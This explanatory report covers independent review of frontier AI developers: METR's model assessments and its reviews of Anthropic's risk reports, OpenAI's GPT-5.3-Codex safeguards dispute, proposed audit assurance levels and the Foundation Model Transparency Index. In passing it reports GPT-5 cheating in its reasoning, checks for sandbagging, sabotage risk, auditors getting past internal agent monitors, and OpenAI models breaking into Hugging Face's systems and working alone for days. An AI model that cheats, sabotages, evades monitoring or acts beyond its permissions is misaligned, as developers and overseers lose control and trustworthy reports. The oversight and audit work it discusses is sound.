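As part of its 2025 work on GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI whether the test results could be misleading, using a set of questions that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning. This turned up many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had redacted details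 of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that the redactions did not affect the conclusions, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

A year later, METR relied even more on the developer. METR (2026) based its judgment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model, with the reasoning visible. The Forum would call these tests robustness work. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

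METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under a similar unpaid agreement. It found a substantial improvement over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, 47 days before METR published them (METR, 2026). By publication, METR had finished a much deeper study of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

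A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the developer's own staff and systems are already using. METR argued in January 2025 that such internal use can be dangerous, and in 2026 it began to test models and safeguards inside the companies.

The first such exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk over one month that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers from within. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled them. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the rest. METR had better terms here than for Mythos 5.1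 that September, when Anthropic could propose changes to the text.

A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also succeeded. An auditor would normally come back to check that flaws had been fixed. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

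### Checking Anthropic's arguments

METR's confirmation work has mostly concerned Anthropic. It began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging important work was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the full and redacted drafts of the report. METR considered this review much closer to the scrutiny it hoped for, but acknowledged that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

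METR received an unredacted version of a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 on 3 March 2026 and published its review nine days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

The next review was much more critical. In its first full Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, also on non-public tests and internal monitoring. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown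 that people judge such matters badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a noticeable error with only 16 respondents.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. Anthropic had reached the right answer with a poor argument, and someone who read only the conclusion would not have known that the argument was poor.

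METR published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, which had become the main question by the autumn.

### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered four kinds of danger from February to July (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. It also disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to catch misuse had gone unnoticed at the company for eleven months. A reviewer who works only from such a report can't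 learn of a gap like that until the company has found and reported it.

METR reviewed two of the four parts, on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions.

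For the part on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

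Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the unpublished figures that one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly two rather than less than two.

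The public sentence was defensible as Anthropic's best guess, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, a far smaller margin than the likely error in any such estimate. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold, while Anthropic privately considered it plausible that it already had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its private writing and found that the company had publicly understated this possibility, which no test of a model could have shown. It published the finding on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after Anthropic's report, when Anthropic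 had already released newer models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data.

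METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included detailed measurements from training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor tried them.

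Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

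Access made a difference in at least two ways. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, which no outsider could have seen from the public models. METR could also compare the impressions of Anthropic's staff with the data. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run or find that the experiments lead nowhere.

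But readers could not check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss items including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

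The public evidence does not settle the size of the acceleration, since the index alone is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR judged the true figure to be about two, partly using evidence that the public can't see, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The material on bottlenecks is particularly important because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. News reports mostly carried the headline finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, which is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks.

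Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could spread the danger. But it also gives a company reason to withhold more evidence the faster its research accelerates. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but wanted Congress to see the full version.

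Even METR did not establish how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It had planned to check, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway.

### How the reviews compare with an audit

METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 meets some of the conditions for an independent audit much better than others.

| Condition | Tests before release | Reviews of Risk Reports | November assessment |
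|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outside party | Yes, but Anthropic could edit the summary | Yes, but Anthropic could veto the October review | Yes, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Non-public evidence | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | The private report; for automated research, internal data too | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Developer's claims | Few | The main subject | Mainly METR's own estimate |
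| Developer's conduct | No | Hardly at all | Hardly at all; Anthropic dropped the compute check |
| Stated standard | None | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | None |

METR was independent, but not completely. It disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also pointed out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Although METR forgoes fees, its need for access puts it under pressure similar to that on an auditor who depends on a client's fees.

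The largest gap in these reviews is that they did not systematically check whether Anthropic's staff had carried out the tests that the framework requires, whether the right people saw the results before a release, or whether the safeguards in use matched the ones in the Risk Report. Anthropic's earlier promise of an annual review covered these procedural questions. METR's attacks on the monitoring systems did show how some of Anthropic's safeguards worked in practice.

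The missing standard is harder to supply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, still thinks verification is a valuable aim. METR could find a miscounted survey answer without an agreed standard, but it had to use its own judgment to decide whether a "low" risk was really low. METR has been careful about the word "audit", and wrote in an early note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

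The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the architecture of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, which had begun in August, Anthropic still had the broader right to redact anything non-public.

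Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR's researchers may come to see as much as those examiners do, but they have only Anthropic's permission to be there, not the legal power that bank examiners have.

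## What a full audit needs and why developers have not had one

METR's researchers inside Anthropic can now see much of what an auditor would want. A full audit would also need a standard to judge the company by, an auditor the company does not control, enough people who can do the work, a result that outsiders can read, and some consequence for failing. No frontier developer has had all of this at once. Some of the obstacles are technical, but others remain because developers have had little reason to remove them.

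### A standard to audit against

An auditor has to know in advance what would count as breaking a promise, and safety frameworks often leave that unclear. Homewood and colleagues give two examples from 2025. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, and Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". It is hard to think of anything either company could do that would violate these statements.

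Developers have a legitimate reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since Anthropic's first policy fixed its tests in advance and the company later had to drop them. But vague wording also suits a company that wants to launch a product, and outsiders can't tell from the text which reason mattered more.

Homewood and colleagues suggest changes that would keep most of the flexibility. A company could say what would lead it to consult experts, instead of saying it "may" consult them. It could also name the sources it will follow as security practice changes, and the person who must act on them.

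Yes-or-no controls work less well for a promise to do something competently, so a reviewer could instead grade how mature the company's process is. For example, a company might promise to forecast when models will reach a dangerous threshold. At the lowest of five grades, it makes few or no forecasts. At the third, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in planning. At the fifth, its forecasters perform as well as the best anywhere, and the reviewer can recalculate their scores.

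All this helps an auditor check whether a company kept its own rules, but there are no agreed, detailed criteria yet for judging whether the rules are good enough. Brundage and colleagues would set durable general goals and let the methods change, roughly as the US oversight board for financial auditors does. They also mention a proposal for governments to set a tolerable level of risk and let private bodies decide how to stay below it. That would supply the missing standard, but someone would first have to work out how to measure the risk.

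### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute from February 2026 shows how much can depend on one clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" when a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity. The concern is that a model skilled at hacking could get around the controls on it while OpenAI's staff are using it.

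On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI was monitoring the model's use inside the company, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

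The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. That would violate California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

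The requirement does not mention autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading. But OpenAI describes the risk in the next column of the same table, and writes there that some of the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, though most people checking what the company had promised would look at the list of requirements.

Under OpenAI's interpretation, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust test for. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a public test of command-line tasks, and on its staff's judgment. Other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also applied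 opposite burdens of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

The public documents do not settle the dispute. An auditor could come much closer to settling it with the kinds of evidence Homewood and colleagues list for compliance reviews.

| Question for the auditor | Records | Interviews | Tests |
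|---|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI think the clause meant before the release? | Drafts of the framework; minutes and approval emails from before 5 February | The clause's authors; members of the Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Was the internal use "large-scale"? | Logs showing how many staff and automated agents used the model, and with what permissions | Heads of research teams | Compare the logs with computing records to find unlisted use |
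| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Scores on the substitute tests; written expert judgments; reports from outside testers | The staff who made the judgment; those who gave the model its longest tasks | Long tasks chosen by the auditor, on a version that rarely refuses |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | Any safeguards report; alerts from the monitoring system and the time staff took to read them | Monitoring engineers | Stage a forbidden action and see whether anyone stops it in time |
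| Who approved the release, and what did they know? | The group's recommendation and the final decision, with dates | The people who decided | Trace one test result from the laboratory to the decision |

An auditor would probably learn the most from records made before the release. OpenAI's explanation is credible if those records show that staff already read the clause narrowly, but not if they show that staff had planned to build the safeguards and changed their reading when the work fell behind. Homewood and colleagues rate board minutes and approval emails as only moderately confidential, so an auditor could investigate this without seeing OpenAI's most sensitive systems. They rate the logs and monitoring tools needed to test the safeguards as highly confidential.

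The auditor might still conclude that nobody can determine whether OpenAI complied. But Homewood and colleagues also want reviewers to point out commitments that need clearer definitions. OpenAI had published the clause ten months before the release, so a review during that time could have caught the ambiguity.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The incident involved later models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the model's successors lack it.

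Johnston also thought the models had reached the Critical level, but he acknowledged OpenAI could dispute this because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the level but promised a technical report. In September, OpenAI wrote that misaligned actions are also a danger during internal development. It said it had used its two-week pause in training to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

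### Access to non-public evidence

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. As in the fictional Larkfield example, a finding about the public chatbot does not cover the unfiltered models that staff use. The auditor may also miss a user who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions across several accounts.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how deeply an auditor had looked.

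| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
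| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view inside the models; safety documents, decision records and sample logs; interviews across the company | Months at least | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
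| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and described the costs as very uncertain. They based the dates for the upper two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

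They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include any company that has produced a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. They leave open who should need the upper two levels, though they suggest that AAL-4 might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but admit that work at this level would not qualify as an audit in some other fields.

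After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex requires at least an AAL-2 audit. A fee of around $1 million is small for the largest developers, so price alone can't explain why they haven't bought such audits.

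Fear of leaks better explains why developers have not had a full audit. An auditor with deep access could expose model weights, weak points in a company's security or a launch date. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer may also worry about sharing an auditor with its rivals.

These are good reasons to control access but not to refuse it. In merger talks, companies let a small "clean team" study confidential data and keep its members away from related business decisions. A developer can likewise have auditors read documents on site, record which files they open, and divide sensitive subjects among them. Anthropic already holds an outside certificate for information security, and OpenAI has promised outside audits of its security controls. For the most sensitive material, Anthropic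 and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the tester's questions, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Testers need this protection too, because a test loses its value if the developer trains on it. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often won't promise to avoid such training.

Models also change before a long audit can finish. An AAL-2 audit takes months, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. Some developers have updated a model during an outside test, which made the earlier results useless.

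Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and security culture once or twice a year and review important training runs and releases as they happen, while software monitored filters and settings for changes. A certificate would name the version and safeguards it covered and would lapse after a significant change. Nobody has agreed on what counts as significant. If minor changes count, certificates will lapse constantly, but too high a threshold would leave them in force after they no longer describe the system accurately. Rapid change is a strong reason not to make every release wait for a months-long audit, but a much weaker reason not to audit how a company makes its decisions.

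### An auditor the developer does not control

A company under audit normally chooses and pays its auditor. The standard example of the conflict of interest this can create is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, and it had a strong financial reason to keep Enron as a client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited such conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

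Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors have a reason to protect their reputations, because companies like to hire reputable auditors. But Andersen was one of the most respected accounting firms in the world, and its reputation did not prevent the failure.

AI auditors would depend even more on individual clients because there are few frontier developers. Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues counted only twelve companies that had published a safety framework. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other customers.

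The shortage of experts also makes it hard to find independent auditors. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in a developer, and some have recently worked for one. Excluding all of them might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could still help with a narrow technical task. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has issued its first standard, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their payment does not depend on the findings.

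Such rules don't help much if the auditor still hopes the company will hire it again. Even METR, which takes no fees, needs developers to give it access. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers want accurate findings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, although this incentive works better for ordinary business losses than for a catastrophe that no policy could cover. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and wanted progress on them by the end of 2026.

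Letting a company's staff act for the regulator has a poor record. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

### Enough competent auditors

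Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees and METR between 21 and 50. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

Few organisations have all the skills an audit requires. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of possible reviewer. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Groups such as METR and Apollo know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review at that time. Law firms are good at investigations and interviews, and security firms are good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

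The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire the specialists. This complicates the contracts and may make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, so Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to answer for the whole audit.

Auditors are scarce partly because no one has had to hire them. In consumer products, testing laboratories multiplied once enough manufacturers needed certificates, often because a law required them. But a sudden legal requirement to audit every AI developer would encourage quick, shallow reports. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with specialist qualifications and extra training for academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also want public reports, at least quarterly, on how much competent auditing capacity exists, so that lawmakers don't demand more than auditors can deliver.

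### A result that outsiders can read

A useful report would state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, the level of assurance, and the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to redact, Brundage and colleagues would let an arbitrator or a standards body decide. Anthropic had the final say on redactions in METR's November study.

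Developers have a legal reason to avoid such reports. Homewood and colleagues warn that if a review shows a company knew about a danger and did not respond, someone who later suffers harm could use the review as evidence of negligence. Employees may also withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a launch.

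A developer could sue an auditor over an honest report that damaged sales or the share price. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they would examine, so they may decline to audit the most dangerous systems, where an audit would be most useful.

Developers can get around the problem by having a law firm conduct the review, since in many places attorney-client privilege protects what it finds. That helps the company but makes it easier to keep the findings from the public. Brundage and colleagues prefer a narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional rules, and they say that developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a law. They warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

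A good audit can help a company in court by showing that it took reasonable care, though companies understandably fear that it will create evidence against them. A company that avoids audits may still have emails showing what its managers knew.

### A consequence for failing

In a voluntary review, the company decides what happens if it fails. Homewood and colleagues describe three options. The company could carry on as before, delay certain steps (such as a release or a training run) until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most demanding proposal would delay those steps only until the company complies in key areas, and they would let a company act on only the findings it agrees with. A company that chooses both its reviewer and the findings it accepts risks little except bad publicity.

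SB 53 recently made it possible to fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but it does not require anyone to inspect the developer for compliance. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on what outsiders can work out from public documents. Much of the evidence against OpenAI in February, including the admission about monitoring, came from its own system card, so the company would have been harder to accuse if it had published less.

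Unless all developers have to be audited, one that volunteers takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. It has to commit staff time, risks delays, and may have to publish its weaknesses while a competitor makes the same safety claims without any evidence. A company that favours audits can therefore still have a commercial reason to wait for the others.

Brundage and colleagues would begin with governments, which could require audits before they buy AI systems for health care or defence, and insurers, which could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. These measures would put little pressure on a developer that doesn't sell to governments or large companies, so a general legal requirement, like the one Illinois will have from 2028, might still be necessary.

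In other industries, such requirements often followed a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after a poisonous drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders supported the first federal safety law in 1926 because they thought air travel could not succeed commercially without it.

### Starting with a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers begin with voluntary reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. Their proposal combines the main design choices into three packages, which a company can mix.

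| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with an AI evaluation group | The same, with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, logs and the models |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Turn the main promises into a few controls | Use a detailed set of controls |
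| Publication | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary privately | Publish the summary; share details privately |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay certain steps until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain steps until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Studies from other fields suggest that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A published result could also reassure competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their commitments depend on what their rivals do, but neither can easily see whether those rivals are keeping their promises.

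The packages would differ greatly in practice. A minimalist review of OpenAI in early 2026 would probably have missed the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex unless the board had discussed it. The public would have learned only that a review took place. The more ambitious package includes internal procedures and interviews, so it could have shown how OpenAI's staff understood the clause. Only the comprehensive package would have tested whether the monitoring worked.

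Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the cheaper packages for a first review. The minimalist one might help a company learn how to work with a reviewer, but it gives outsiders almost no assurance. A company that chooses the review date can wait until its records look good. Annual reviews prevent that, though staff may behave better for a few weeks and then relax. A review before each major release would examine the company when it matters most, but the company would also have the strongest reason to resist because the review could delay the launch.

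### Box-ticking and false assurance

A common objection is that auditors end up filling in checklists while the public feels safer than it should. The history of financial auditing strongly supports this objection. Since Enron, US inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures mechanically and paying too little attention to detail. Auditors also have a weak record of finding deliberate fraud. Many people think a clean audit rules fraud out, although auditors promise only "reasonable assurance".

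AI auditors would have a harder job than financial auditors, who mostly check statements about the past year against accounting rules that many companies share. An AI auditor would have to judge, without an agreed set of rules, whether a system that keeps changing could contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive records on a large scale, so confidentiality does not make audits impossible. But the comparison gives no reason to treat a clean AI audit report as proof of safety.

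Auditors can make box-ticking less likely by working more like penetration testers, the security specialists companies hire to break into their systems by any route they can find. METR's staff did something similar when they attacked the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests and to widen an audit when they find something suspicious. An oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. Auditors would still need some common rules, because otherwise a developer could look for the most lenient auditor.

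False assurance is the more serious risk. People are more likely to believe a clean report from a respected firm than a developer's own statement, so a shallow audit could do more harm than no audit. Stating the assurance level would help if readers understood that an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

The harm would be greater if lawmakers gave audited companies broad protection from lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues oppose granting such protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. They also acknowledge that no level provides a guarantee. An AAL-3 auditor could examine everything a company does and still miss a flaw in the safety methods that the whole industry uses.

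## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers

Without routine audits, outsiders depend largely on what AI companies choose to publish. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley give each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its flagship model. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt for many purposes, roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.) The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was also meant to push companies to disclose more.

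The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. About two-thirds of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. They announced the 2025 results on 9 December in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

The 2025 edition is still the latest as of early December 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models it covers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper.

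### The 100 questions

Each of the 100 indicators is a question about disclosure that the researchers score 0 or 1. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort them into three groups:

- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers the resources that go into building a model, such as data, human labour, computing power, energy and money.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company releases it.
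- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers who uses the model and for what, the rules for using it, and what the company does about misuse.

Companies disclose least about the upstream group. In 2025 they earned on average 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points.

All the indicators have equal weight, according to a reply about the index's first edition, published on AI Snake Oil, a blog that index co-author Sayash Kapoor helps to run. Naming a web crawler therefore counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. Only a few questions bear directly on a safety framework, such as whether the company discloses its risk thresholds, so a company's total score is a poor measure of how good its framework is or how much the company has disclosed about it.

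EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, argued on related grounds that the first edition really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. The objection has some force, because a company that publishes its model's weights lets outsiders examine the model themselves, but it gets one point for that, the same as for publishing its terms of use. The 2025 edition is stricter about some things that matter to researchers. For instance, the team now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts.

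### From choosing companies to publishing scores

The team designed the 2025 indicators between January and March of that year and had outside reviewers comment on them. In late April it contacted 23 companies, which it chose for their prominence and for variety in location and type of model. It left out non-profit and academic developers, and companies that had not released a foundation model in 2025.

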